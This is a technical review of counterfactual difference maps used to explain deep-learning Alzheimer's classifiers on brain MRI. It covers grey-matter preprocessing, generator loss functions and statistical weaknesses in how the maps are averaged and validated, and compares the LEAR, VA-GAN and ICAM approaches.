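# Counterfactual difference maps as explanations of Alzheimer's classifiers on brain MRI: what they reveal and how far to trust them

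## Alzheimer's disease on MRI and the classifiers to be explained

A counterfactual difference map shows what would have to change in a person's brain scan for a diagnostic program to label it differently. The program is usually a neural network that takes a magnetic resonance image (MRI) and returns a diagnosis such as "Alzheimer's disease" or "cognitively normal". A second network redraws the scan until the first network's diagnosis changes. Subtracting the original scan from the redrawn one gives a map of where the second network added or removed brain tissue. Researchers make these maps because diagnostic networks return a label without a reason, which leaves a doctor little basis for accepting or rejecting it.

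### What MRI shows of the disease

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. Two abnormal proteins, amyloid and tau, build up in the brain for years before memory fails. Structural MRI shows the tissue loss that comes later, but not the proteins themselves. According to the 2026 review *Alzheimer's disease*, the key sign is shrinkage of the medial (inner) temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, both involved in memory. The cortex of the temporal and parietal lobes also thins, and the fluid-filled ventricles at the centre of the brain widen.

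The shrinkage spreads in roughly this order, according to another 2026 review, *The Role of Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy (MRS), Diffusion‐Tensor‐Imaging (DTI) and Structural MRI*. It appears first in the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus, then in the temporal, parietal and frontal cortex, the thalamus and the cingulate gyri, and only late in the cerebellum and occipital cortex.

Ageing causes similar changes in a healthy brain, but more slowly. *Alzheimer's disease* reports that the hippocampus shrinks by about 4.5% a year in patients and 1.5% in healthy people, and the whole brain by about 1% and 0.5%. Rates also vary considerably among healthy people. *Lower hippocampal volumes at baseline are associated with higher volume loss* (2025) reports an average hippocampal loss of 1.57% a year in its own healthy volunteers, and cites figures from 0.32% to 2.34% for people aged 70 and over.

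*The relationship between hippocampal changes in healthy aging and Alzheimer's disease* (Woodward, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) reviews 15 studies that scanned the same people repeatedly. It concludes that the differences between normal ageing, mild impairment and Alzheimer's are "quantitative rather than qualitative". In one of the studies, the hippocampus shrank by about 3 cubic millimetres a month in people with normal cognition, 5.5 in those with mild impairment and 8 in those with Alzheimer's.

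A single scan shows the size of a brain structure but not how fast it is shrinking, so measurements from people ageing normally and people with Alzheimer's overlap. The 2025 review *Brain and retina in Alzheimer's disease* puts this overlap at 25% for the hippocampus and 45% for the whole brain, which means that roughly a quarter of patients have a hippocampus of normal size. Age is therefore a confounder, because it influences both the diagnosis and the brain's appearance. A network trained to recognise Alzheimer's may partly have learned to recognise old age, and a map of its decisions would show thin cortex and wide ventricles in either case.

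### The scans and their labels

Most of these classifiers learn from scans of one North American cohort, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* (Resen, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) found it to be the main dataset across 70 studies. Oh, Heo and colleagues used 1,540 ADNI scans, one from each person's first visit, in *A Quantitatively Interpretable Model for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction using Deep Counterfactuals* (2023; published in *NeuroImage* in 2025). Of these people, 433 were cognitively normal (CN), 748 had mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 359 had Alzheimer's disease dementia (AD). They repeated their analyses on 745 people from a Korean cohort in Gwangju.

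People with MCI have measurable trouble with memory or thinking but still manage their daily lives; it becomes dementia when they no longer can. The labels follow clinical criteria, including the mini-mental state examination, a short test scored out of 30, and the clinical dementia rating, which grades how much the impairment affects everyday life. They are clinical judgements rather than measurements of proteins in the brain, and the two can disagree. The middle label, MCI, also groups people with different outcomes. Within three years, 251 of the 748 people with MCI had progressed to AD and the other 497 had not.

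### From a scan to a grey-matter density map

An MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of brightness values. Each cell, called a voxel, is usually about a millimetre across. The full-size volumes that Oh and colleagues process measure 193 × 229 × 193 voxels, or about 8.5 million voxels. Raw brightness is a poor basis for comparing people because the same voxel may fall in one person's hippocampus and just outside another's. Researchers address this by converting each scan into an estimate of how much grey matter the person has at every point of a standard brain.

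To start the conversion, software strips the skull from the scan and registers the brain to a standard template, MNI152, by shifting, turning and scaling it. Next, the software segments the brain by estimating the probability that each voxel holds grey matter (where the cell bodies of neurons lie), white matter (the fibres between them) or fluid. A second, non-linear registration then stretches and squeezes the grey-matter image locally until each fold and structure lines up with its counterpart in the template.

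This last step removes evidence of shrinkage from the image. Suppose a patient's hippocampus takes up 3 cubic centimetres and the template's takes up 4. The warp stretches the small hippocampus to fill the larger space, and every voxel there appears full of grey matter, as it would in a healthy person. To restore the difference, the software multiplies each voxel by the Jacobian determinant of the warp, which is the ratio of a piece of tissue's volume before the warp to its volume afterwards. Here the ratio is 3/4, so each voxel drops to 0.75, and summing 0.75 over 4 cubic centimetres gives the original 3.

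In symbols, let φ carry each point *x* of the template to the matching point of the patient's brain, and let *g* be the fraction of grey matter at that point. The corrected value is

*m*(*x*) = *g*(φ(*x*)) × |det *D*φ(*x*)|

and the sum of *m* over any region of the template equals the amount of grey matter in the matching region of the patient.

*Neuroanatomical correlates of psychopathology in antipsychotic-naïve schizophrenia* explains that corrected images can be used to test for differences in the absolute amount of grey matter, and uncorrected images for differences in its concentration. Oh and colleagues apply the correction, so their "density maps" measure volume, despite their name. The values are not in millilitres, because the earlier linear step scaled each brain towards the size of the template and the correction does not undo that scaling.

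Finally, the software blurs the map slightly to soften irrelevant detail, using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres in this study. Researchers then usually average the voxels within each region of interest (ROI), a named area in a brain atlas, which reduces millions of values to about a hundred.

### How a network learns to diagnose

The usual classifier is a three-dimensional convolutional neural network. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, describe a small one that shows the parts clearly. A convolutional layer slides a filter of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels across the whole scan and computes, at each position, a weighted sum of the 27 values beneath it. Eight filters produce eight new volumes. A further layer moves its filters two voxels at a time, which halves the grid in every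 direction. The network repeats this pair of layers four times, and two final layers combine what remains into one score per diagnosis. A function called softmax turns the scores *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Tinauer's network has two outputs, AD and normal. A network for CN, MCI and AD has three.

Training sets the filter weights, which start out random. For each scan, the algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The algorithm then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the full set of training scans 30 times in this case. No one specifies where the hippocampus is or that it matters, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss. This is why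 people want to find out afterwards which pattern it learned.

Tinauer and colleagues used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 controls, matched the groups by age and sex, and kept each person's scans within a single training, validation or test set. They cut their network from 42 million weights to 0.3 million because the larger version overfitted the training data. Average test accuracy was 71% on scans with the skull and 82% on scans with it removed, but they trace much of the network's behaviour to the brain outline that skull removal creates.

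Many published figures are higher. Resen and colleagues report that studies usually exceed 90% when they separate AD from CN, and reach about 70–85% when they sort people into all three stages or predict which people with MCI will develop AD. But Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies and found accuracies of 66–90% where researchers had confirmed that no person appeared in both the training and the test data, and 95–99% where such an overlap was likely. With an overlap, a network can score well by recognising individual brains from its training data. In one study that tried both arrangements, accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the overlap was removed. Only about one study in six tested its network on an outside dataset. *ConvNeXt–KAN* (2026) notes that accuracies near 99% on one popular public collection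 still commonly come from splitting the data by image instead of by person.

The neural models that Oh and colleagues compared on ADNI are consistent with this more cautious assessment. Their accuracy was 92–93% for CN against AD, 71–76% for CN against MCI, and 57–67% for the three-way choice. The last two results are weaker than they look, because labelling everyone in that sample as MCI would be right 63% of the time for CN against MCI and 49% of the time for the three-way choice.

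The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a more disease-like score than a randomly chosen control. A meta-analysis cited in *Brain and retina in Alzheimer's disease* found that hippocampal volume alone achieves an AUC of 0.91 for AD against controls and 0.73 for MCI against controls. The neural models on ADNI achieved 0.92–0.94 and 0.71–0.77 on the same two tasks. These results come from different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hippocampal volume could account for most of these networks' performance.

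### Two ways to explain a diagnosis

Someone faced with a network's diagnosis can ask which voxels mattered. The answer is an attribution map, or heatmap, which colours each part of the scan by its importance to the output. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, review the main families of methods, and three names recur in work on Alzheimer's:

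- Grad-CAM weights the volumes from a late convolutional layer by their influence on the score for a diagnosis, and overlays their sum on the scan as a coarse patch of heat.
- Integrated gradients averages the network's sensitivity to each voxel over a series of images running from a blank one to the real scan.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation shares the output score out backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it has assigned all of it to voxels.

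We can also ask what would have to differ for the diagnosis to change, and the answer is called a counterfactual explanation. *Robust multi-task feature selection with counterfactual explanation for schizophrenia identification* (2025) repeats a standard example, in which a bank refuses a loan to a man with a credit score of 600 but would have granted it at 700. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) give such explanations their own category in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of about 409 studies.

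A simple example shows how a heatmap differs from a counterfactual. Suppose a classifier uses only hippocampal volume and labels anything under 3 cubic centimetres as AD. For a healthy person with a volume of 3.4 cubic centimetres, a heatmap would highlight the hippocampus. A counterfactual would shrink it by just over 0.4 cubic centimetres, showing the direction and size of the change that would alter the label, as well as its location.

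For real scans, a generative network must redraw the image so that it gets the target label and still looks like a brain. The network adds a change *M* to the original scan *x* to produce the counterfactual image *x*′ = *x* + *M*. The difference map is *G*(*x*′) − *G*(*x*), where *G* converts an image to a grey-matter density map. When the target label is AD, negative values mark places where the counterfactual image has less grey matter than the original scan.

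Researchers still disagree about what such a map depicts. *Learn-Explain-Reinforce* (2021), from which Oh and colleagues took their generator, calls its maps both "data-driven and model-induced knowledge", and later positions divide roughly along that line. Oh and colleagues read the average of many difference maps as an estimate of what the disease does to the brain. In *DBCE* (2023), Peters, Lebrat and colleagues treat the map as the smallest anatomically plausible change that flips the network's prediction, and so as a picture of the classifier. A third position is that reading a difference map as an effect of the disease requires an explicit causal model of how age, sex and diagnosis shape the brain. The most sceptical critics hold that visual explanations are too unreliable to guide patient care, whatever they depict.

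## How a grey-matter difference map is made

Oh, Suk and their colleagues at Korea University developed this method over three studies. *Born Identity Network* (Oh, Yoon and Suk, 2020) introduced a generator that could redraw a scan to fit any of several labels. *Learn-Explain-Reinforce*, or LEAR, improved the generator. The *NeuroImage* study by Oh and colleagues added the conversion to grey matter and averaging over many people.

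*LiCoL*, the public code for the *NeuroImage* study by Oh, Heo and colleagues, first trains a classifier and freezes its weights. It then trains the generator against that classifier, computes the grey-matter differences and averages them.

### The generator

The classifier is a ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network. *Deep Counterfactual-Guided MRI Feature Representation and Quantitatively Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Prediction*, an earlier version of the study by Oh, Heo and colleagues, trained a separate classifier for each pair of labels. On ADNI these classifiers were 89% accurate for CN against AD, 80% for MCI against AD and 65% for CN against MCI. The last figure is barely above the 63% that labelling everyone MCI would give. A map that turns a normal scan into an MCI scan therefore explains a classifier that had learned little about how the two differ.

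The generator is a U-Net, a network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder condenses the scan into smaller and smaller volumes of features, and the decoder builds a full-size image from them. Skip connections carry the encoder's intermediate volumes directly to the decoder, which preserves fine detail.

The encoder in this U-Net is a copy of the classifier's layers with their weights fixed, so only the decoder is trained, whereas most U-Nets train both halves together. The copied layers can already pick out features that separate the diagnoses, which makes the generator easier to train. In their 2020 study, Oh and colleagues also trained the encoder from scratch and got slightly worse maps.

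The target label enters at the skip connections. With three diagnoses, the label is a list of three numbers: [1, 0, 0] for CN, [0, 1, 0] for MCI and [0, 0, 1] for AD. The software copies each number into every voxel of a volume the same size as the features at that level. A target of AD thus adds two volumes of zeros and one volume of ones. A convolution then mixes the label with the features:

τ(*F*ₗ, *t*) = LReLU(Conv(*F*ₗ ⊕ Tile(*t*)))

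In this formula, *F*ₗ stands for the features from layer *l*, *t* is the target label, ⊕ stacks volumes, and LReLU keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones. The decoder turns the mixed features from all levels into the counterfactual map *M*, the change that the software adds to the original scan *x*.

The decoder receives only the classifier's features and the label, so anything the classifier's layers discard cannot influence *M*. The classifier therefore constrains the map, but only weakly, because its early layers retain most of the image.

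The target can also be a mixture of labels. *Learn-Explain-Reinforce* used targets such as [0.3, 0.7, 0], meaning a scan that the classifier would give a 0.3 probability of being CN and 0.7 of being MCI. In its example, the ventricles widened gradually as the target moved towards disease and narrowed as it moved back. The paper acknowledges that the disease does not progress in a straight line between labels.

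### The losses that shape the map

Many different changes to a scan would alter its label, and most of them would look nothing like disease. Training narrows the choice by adjusting the decoder to lower a weighted sum of five penalties, called losses.

The classification loss is the loss from the classifier's own training, now applied to *p*ₜ, the probability that the frozen classifier gives to the target label:

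*L*(class) = −log *p*ₜ(*x* + *M*)

Without this loss, training would not push the generator to change anything. A blank map leaves a real scan unchanged, so the result looks realistic, the map incurs no size penalty, and no correction is needed to return to the original.

The adversarial loss keeps the redrawn scan looking like a brain. It requires another network, the discriminator *D*, which learns to score real scans near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator's penalty for a redrawn scan is

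*L*(adv) = (*D*(*x* + *M*) − 1)²

up to a constant factor. The two networks train against each other, so as the generator improves, the discriminator has to find subtler signs of forgery. The classifier stays fixed throughout. Without the discriminator, the generator could reach the target label with patterns that no brain contains.

A realistic brain need not be the same person's brain, however. The generator could satisfy both of these losses by replacing every scan with one convincing picture of an AD brain, a failure known as mode collapse. The cycle-consistency loss discourages this by requiring a return trip. The generator first redraws *x* under the target label to give *x*′, then redraws *x*′ under the classifier's original output for *x*, to give *x*″. The penalty is the total absolute difference between the start and the end:

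*L*(cycle) = ‖*x*″ − *x*‖₁

If the generator turned every person's scan into the same picture, it could not recover the individual scans. When it converts a scan back, the target is the classifier's original output rather than the doctor's diagnosis. If the classifier wrongly classifies a patient as healthy, the generator has to reproduce that error, which is appropriate for explaining the classifier but less so for showing the disease.

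LEAR added a total-variation loss, which the 2020 version lacked. It sums the absolute differences in brightness between neighbouring voxels along all three axes of the redrawn scan. A single voxel 10 units brighter than a uniform background differs from six neighbours, so it adds 60 to the sum. Without this loss, the redrawn scan can be speckled and pixelated. But the sum covers the whole redrawn scan, including the real edges between brain tissues, so the generator can lower it by softening those edges slightly. This softening would appear in *M* even though it has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

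The last loss penalises the size of the map:

*L*(size) = λ₁‖*M*‖₁ + λ₂‖*M*‖₂

The first term sums the absolute changes at all voxels and pushes minor changes to zero. The second is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and it penalizes large changes most. Without this penalty, the changes in the map could become large enough to erase the person's own anatomy, and the map would highlight much more than is needed to change the label.

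In the 2020 study, Oh and colleagues also present the size penalty as a remedy for adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image, often invisible to a person, makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The penalty is unlikely to help, because adversarial changes are small by design and a penalty on size favours them. The generator can alter the label with the least change by editing the voxels to which the classifier is most sensitive, whether or not the result resembles tissue loss. Protection has to come mainly from the discriminator and the smoothness penalty.

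The same study removed some of the losses one at a time and compared the maps with real changes in patients' scans. The similarity score fell from 0.36 to 0.07 without the classification loss, to 0.28 without the cycle loss and to 0.27 without the size penalty.

In the earlier version of the *NeuroImage* study, Oh and colleagues tuned the weights of the losses so that each loss would affect the generator about equally. They set the weights to 10 for each part of the size penalty, 10 for the generator's adversarial loss, 1 for the cycle loss, 1 for the classification loss and 0.000005 for total variation. A larger weight does not mean that a loss is more important, because the losses are on different scales. Total variation, for instance, is a sum over about a million voxels.

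Different weights would give a different map for the same person and classifier. A heavier size penalty, for example, would shrink the map. The amount of tissue a map adds or removes therefore depends partly on these weights, so it is not a direct measure of how much tissue the disease destroys.

### Converting the redrawn scan to grey matter

The generator's map *M* records changes in brightness, which are hard to read as gains or losses of tissue. In the usual type of structural MRI, fluid is dark, grey matter is intermediate and white matter is bright. Brightening a voxel may turn fluid into tissue at the edge of a ventricle, or grey matter into white on the inner border of the cortex. *M* has the same sign in both places, but grey matter increases in the first and decreases in the second. Oh and colleagues therefore convert both scans to grey-matter density maps before subtracting one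 from the other.

The software that makes these maps needs an ordinary scan, so the generator's output has to be converted back into one. To prepare scans for the classifier, the researchers halve the resolution in each direction, leaving 96 × 114 × 96 voxels. They then clip the brightness values at the 10th and 90th percentiles, subtract the scan's mean brightness and divide by its standard deviation. The conversion has to undo all these steps in reverse order.

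The last step is easy to reverse because the researchers store each scan's mean and standard deviation. The brightness limits are harder to reverse. Suppose the upper limit is 100 and the software cut a voxel's brightness from 130 to 100. For the real scan, the software can restore the value exactly because the original is on file. But if the generator lowers that voxel from 100 to 96, the right value for a full-range scan might be 96, 126 or something else, and there is no record of the correct one.

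Oh and colleagues use histogram matching instead. This technique ranks the voxels of the redrawn scan by brightness and gives each the brightness of the voxel with the same rank in the person's real scan. This gives the redrawn scan a plausible range of values, but it can also undo some of the change that the generator made.

In a piece of brain with 100 voxels, the 30 darkest might be fluid, the next 40 grey matter and the 30 brightest white matter. If the generator turns four grey voxels into fluid, the redrawn piece has 34 fluid voxels. Matching it to the original gives the four brightest fluid voxels, ranked 31 to 34, the brightness of grey matter, which brings the grey matter total back to 40. These need not be the four voxels that the generator changed. If the matching covers the whole scan, it will tend to hide an overall loss of tissue and may make part of the loss appear elsewhere.

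Enlarging the scan to its full size is also only an approximation. Halving the resolution in all three dimensions replaces every eight voxels with one, and enlarging fills the gaps by interpolation. The cortex is about two to four millimetres thick, so at the reduced resolution it is only one or two voxels deep. The generator cannot depict fine thinning at that scale, and enlarging the scan cannot recover the lost detail.

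Both scans then go through the segmentation, registration, volume correction and blurring described earlier, and the software subtracts the real scan's grey-matter map from the counterfactual's. A value of −0.05 at a voxel means the counterfactual has 0.05 less grey matter there than the real scan, on a scale where 1 is a voxel full of grey matter in a brain that already fits the template.

### Differences that come from the processing

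Subtracting one processed scan from the other removes whatever they have in common, but not errors that differ between them. Several steps can produce such errors.

Segmentation relies largely on brightness. A voxel on the border between grey and white matter may contain both, and a slight change in brightness can considerably shift its estimated share of grey matter. The software also estimates the typical brightness of each tissue separately for every scan. A change the generator makes in the temporal lobe can therefore slightly alter these estimates, which in turn can change the segmentation of the frontal lobe.

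Registration adds its own differences, because the software computes a separate warp for each scan. Suppose a voxel is full of grey matter in both scans, but the volume correction is 0.98 in the real scan and 0.96 in the counterfactual. The difference map will show −0.02 at that voxel even though the tissue is the same. Warps are also smooth, so a warp that corrects for a smaller hippocampus also deforms the structures around it. The final blur spreads changes further. With a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, a change at one point still has half its peak height about 2.4 millimetres away.

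Oh and colleagues acknowledge that registration may cause "minor structural distortions" and remove some of each brain's individual shape, but they argue that the corrected values still measure volume and so allow meaningful comparisons between people. This is a reasonable defence of grey-matter maps in general, but it does not address small mismatches between two processed versions of the same person's scan. When the generator's changes are subtle, these mismatches can be as large as the effects of interest.

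As a control, one could have the generator redraw a scan under the label it already has, send the result through the full conversion and subtract. An ideal method would return a blank map, so any difference that appeared would have arisen without a change of label. In the 2020 study, Oh and colleagues did something similar with pictures of coloured shapes. When they had the generator redraw a red cylinder as red, the map still showed minor changes. On brain scans, the grey-matter conversion would add its own errors to those of the generator.

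The map can also be wrong because the generator produces inaccurate anatomy. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model*, argue that counterfactual models struggle to produce plausible brain scans because their training rewards overall appearance and has no explicit means of preserving fine anatomical detail. The discriminator in LEAR has the same limitation because it gives the whole scan a single score, which a slightly misshapen hippocampus may hardly change.

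Researchers could avoid some of the conversion by segmenting scans before training the networks. *An Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis Model via Gray Matter Attention-Guided Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), from a different team, includes tissue segmentation in its data preparation. A generator working directly on grey-matter maps would not need histogram matching or a second registration, but it could explain only classifiers that take these maps as input.

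### Averaging over people

A difference map belongs to one person. To describe a group, Oh and colleagues average the maps of many people into what they call an AD-effect map, which they interpret as an estimate of the "average causal disease effect". For *N* people, with *R*ᵢ the real grey-matter map of person *i* and *C*ᵢ the counterfactual one, the formula is

AD-effect = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*R*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ|

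The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference before averaging. This greatly affects what the map can show, as an example with four people and two voxels illustrates.

| | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Person 2 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Person 3 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Person 4 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Ordinary (signed) average | −0.05 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.05 | 0.05 |

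At voxel A, the counterfactual has less grey matter than the real scan in all four people, as one would expect where the disease destroys tissue. At voxel B, it has more in two people and less in the other two, so there is no consistent effect. The ordinary average separates the two voxels, but the AD-effect map gives both 0.05, so a reader cannot tell which one shows consistent loss.

Oh and colleagues say that they take absolute values to emphasise areas where grey matter changes by a large amount, because the regions sensitive to the disease vary. This makes some sense, since an ordinary average would hide a region that changes strongly but differently from one person to the next, and that region might still be useful to a classifier.

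Absolute values also prevent differences from cancelling when scans are converted in opposite directions. Turning a healthy scan into an AD scan might change a voxel by −0.05, and turning an AD scan into a healthy one might change it by +0.05. Both changes indicate that the disease reduces grey matter, but their signed average is zero. A researcher can avoid this and keep the sign by always subtracting the healthier version from the more diseased one, which makes both differences −0.05.

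The cost of absolute values is that random error no longer averages out. Suppose that the disease has no effect at a voxel, and that processing errors there follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As the number of people grows, the ordinary average approaches zero. The average of the absolute values approaches

σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

With σ = 0.05, this is 0.04 however many people take part. A voxel where everyone loses exactly 0.03 would score 0.03 and rank below a voxel that contains only error. With 400 people, the ordinary average at the error-only voxel would typically lie within about 0.0025 of zero, so the real loss of 0.03 would stand out.

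Segmentation and registration errors are likely to be largest along tissue borders and in cortical folds, where the disease also thins the cortex. An AD-effect map that highlights these areas could therefore reflect either the errors or the thinning. Publishing the signed average next to the absolute one would help readers tell which, and takes almost no extra computation.

### Choosing regions

The AD-effect map has a value at every voxel. Oh and colleagues next kept only the voxels with values above the 99th percentile, at most about 85,000 of the 8.5 million in the full grid.

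Oh and colleagues chose the 99th percentile as the cut-off because it gave the best diagnoses. In the earlier version of the study, they compared three cut-offs by feeding the selected regions to a small classifier and measuring its AUC on validation data. For CN against AD on ADNI, the AUC was 0.94 at the 99th percentile, 0.93 at the 95th and 0.91 at the 90th. For CN against MCI, it was 0.78, 0.75 and 0.74. This is a sound way to select inputs for a classifier, but the cut-off does not mark where the damage ends, because the disease affects much more than the most altered 1% of the brain.

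A percentile cut-off selects the same share of voxels whatever the data contain. Even if a generator produced only noise, a 99th-percentile cut-off would still keep the top 1% of voxels. A statistical test, by contrast, may find no voxel where two groups differ reliably.

To turn voxels into named regions, the researchers lay an atlas called AAL3 over the map. It divides the brain into areas such as the left hippocampus or the right insula, and its numbering runs to 170. For region *r*, let *V*ᵣ be the set of voxels that passed the cut-off and *n*ᵣ their number. The region's score is

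*s*ᵣ = (1/*n*ᵣ) Σ AD-effect(*v*), summed over the voxels *v* in *V*ᵣ

provided that *n*ᵣ reaches a minimum α. Otherwise the score is zero. The researchers then average each person's own grey-matter values over the same voxels, which gives one number per region for every scan.

A region's score averages only the voxels that passed. Suppose 200 voxels of the hippocampus pass with an average of 0.06, and 3,000 voxels of the middle temporal gyrus pass with the same average. Both regions score 0.06, although the change in the temporal gyrus covers 15 times the volume. The minimum α removes regions with only a handful of high voxels, but above that minimum the number of passing voxels doesn't affect the score. A list of selected regions should therefore include how many voxels passed in each.

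### Testing whether the synthetic scans match real ones

The method depends on counterfactual scans that can stand in for real scans with the same label. Oh and colleagues check this with a two-sample *t*-test, which compares the averages of two groups. For instance, they compare the grey-matter maps of real AD patients with those of other people whose scans the generator redrew as AD. They take the result to mean that the synthetic maps follow the "identical distribution" of the real ones, and then treat the two as one category.

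A *t*-test cannot establish this. It assumes that the two averages are equal and measures how compatible the data are with that assumption. If the *p*-value is below 0.05, the researcher rejects the assumption. If it is above 0.05, the test has not detected a difference, which may be because none exists or because the groups are too small or too varied to reveal one.

Suppose that real AD patients have an average grey-matter value of 0.60 in the hippocampus and the synthetic ones 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. With 20 scans in each group,

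*t* = 0.03 / (0.10 × √(2/20)) ≈ 0.95

and *p* is about 0.35, so the test finds no significant difference. With 359 scans in each group, the number of AD patients in the ADNI sample, the same gap gives *t* ≈ 4.0 and a *p*-value below 0.001. The generator is equally inaccurate in both cases. In the smaller sample, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with an error three times as large as the true one.

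An equivalence test would be more suitable. The researchers would first choose the largest gap they could tolerate, for example 0.02. They would then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lay between −0.02 and 0.02. A small or noisy sample would then make the claim harder to support rather than easier.

Two distributions can have the same average and still differ. If half of the real patients have a value of 0.4 and half have 0.8, their average is 0.6. A generator that gave everyone 0.6 would match that average but not the value of any real patient. Checking the spread of values and the relationships between regions would reveal this failure.

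The two groups also probably shouldn't match. A counterfactual scan of a healthy 70-year-old should show what that person's brain would look like with AD at 70. In Oh and colleagues' supplementary data, the mean age in the Gwangju cohort is 70.2 for the CN group and 74.9 for the AD group. A generator that changed only the signs of disease would therefore produce AD scans of brains nearly five years younger, on average, than those in the real AD scans, and a large enough test should detect the difference. A generator that also made the healthy brains look older would match the real patients better and pass the test more easily.

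The field has no agreed alternative to the *t*-test. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of standard evaluation protocols among the main obstacles to generating realistic brain scans, along with scarce data and the complexity of brain structure.

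## The maps as evidence of what the disease does to the brain

The argument for reading a difference map as a picture of the disease is that healthy brains vary, so comparing a patient with someone else can hide what he has lost. Suppose Alzheimer's shrank a man's hippocampus from 4.2 cubic centimetres to 3.6, while his healthy neighbour's has always measured 3.5. Comparing the two men would miss the loss of 0.6, which appears only when the patient is compared with his own healthy brain. Nobody can scan the brain he would have had without the disease, but a generator trained on many other people's scans can try to draw it.

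A generator may also give a more complete picture of the damage than a heatmap. A classifier can label a scan correctly using only some of the signs of disease, so its heatmap may leave out the rest. To make a patient's scan pass for a healthy one, a generator must narrow the ventricles and thicken the cortex as well as change the hippocampus, because any remaining sign of disease would distinguish the scan from a healthy one.

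### Learning a map without a classifier

Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, based their method, VA-GAN, on this second argument. They point out that when two parts of an image carry the same information about the label, a network can rely on the stronger one and discard the other, so an explanation of that network will miss the discarded part.

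They demonstrated the problem with 10,000 artificial images. Half contained only blurred noise and stood for healthy people. The other half, the "patients", also had a square in the centre and another in either the upper left or the lower right. The central square was enough to tell the groups apart, and integrated gradients and a related heatmap method tended to mark only that square, mostly its edges. VA-GAN marked both squares in full. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, its maps reached 0.94 and integrated gradients 0.36. A coarser heatmap method found both squares most of the time, so not every explanation of a classifier fails this way.

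VA-GAN consists of a map generator *M* and a critic *D*, which scores scans much as LEAR's discriminator does. The generator takes an AD scan *x* and produces a map *M*(*x*). Added to the scan, the map should make it look like one from a comparison group. Training looks for the *M* that minimises, and the *D* that maximises,

average *D*(comparison scans) − average *D*(*x* + *M*(*x*))

while a penalty on ‖*M*(*x*)‖₁ keeps the change small. No diagnostic classifier takes part, although someone must already have sorted the scans by diagnosis.

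Baumgartner and colleagues trained VA-GAN on ADNI scans of 1,288 people, comparing AD with MCI rather than with normal cognition. They chose MCI because some people had been scanned both before and after they progressed to AD, so the maps could be checked against real changes in their brains. The maps therefore leave out any damage that people with MCI and AD share.

The maps marked the hippocampus and the area around the ventricles. In a patient with more advanced disease, they also marked the temporal lobe. The heatmaps were noisy and tended to mark only the hippocampal area. This fits the argument about redundant evidence, but unlike with an artificial image, nobody knows the full extent of the damage in a real brain.

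VA-GAN also needs no non-linear registration, so its maps avoid the errors that come from warping each brain to a template. In a variant called DeFI-GAN, the generator produces a deformation. According to Munroe and colleagues, this deformation turns an AD scan into an MCI scan, and the resulting maps are sparser than VA-GAN's. A deformation can only move, stretch or shrink tissue, so the approach suits diseases in which tissue loss is the main sign.

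### What matching two groups can establish

The critic in VA-GAN compares groups of scans, because there is no healthy version of the same patient for it to look at. If training succeeded perfectly, the altered scans would have the same average as the comparison group. It follows that

average of *M*(*x*) = average comparison scan − average AD scan

A researcher could calculate the right-hand side by subtraction, without a generator. If the patients are older than the comparison group, the right-hand side includes some effects of ageing. So does the average map, even though each map compares a person's scan with an altered version of it. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their method also captures ageing.

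The individual maps could still add information, but different sets of maps can match the groups equally well. Suppose two patients have hippocampi of 2 and 3 cubic centimetres, and two people in the comparison group have hippocampi of 3 and 4. One generator adds 1 cubic centimetre to each patient's hippocampus. Another adds 2 to the first patient's and nothing to the second's. Both reproduce the comparison group exactly, and both incur the same size penalty because the total change is 2 cubic centimetres in each case. The network's design will favour one of the two solutions, but not because of any evidence about what each patient lost.

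This considerably weakens the argument from within-person comparison. The altered scan removes differences between individuals only if the generator has correctly separated features of the person from features of the disease.

### Separating disease features from the rest

In *ICAM*, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2020) tried to make that separation explicit. Their network condenses each scan into two codes. The content code should hold what the diagnostic groups have in common, such as the position and folding of brain structures. During training, a discriminator learns to predict the diagnosis from this code, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. The attribute code should hold what differs between the groups, and a classification layer predicts the diagnosis from it.

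A generator rebuilds the scan from both codes. To change the diagnosis, the software keeps the content code and draws random attribute codes until the classification layer assigns one to the other group. The map is the rebuilt scan minus the original. Repeating the draw many times gives an average map and a variance map, which shows where the maps differ most. VA-GAN can produce only one map per scan.

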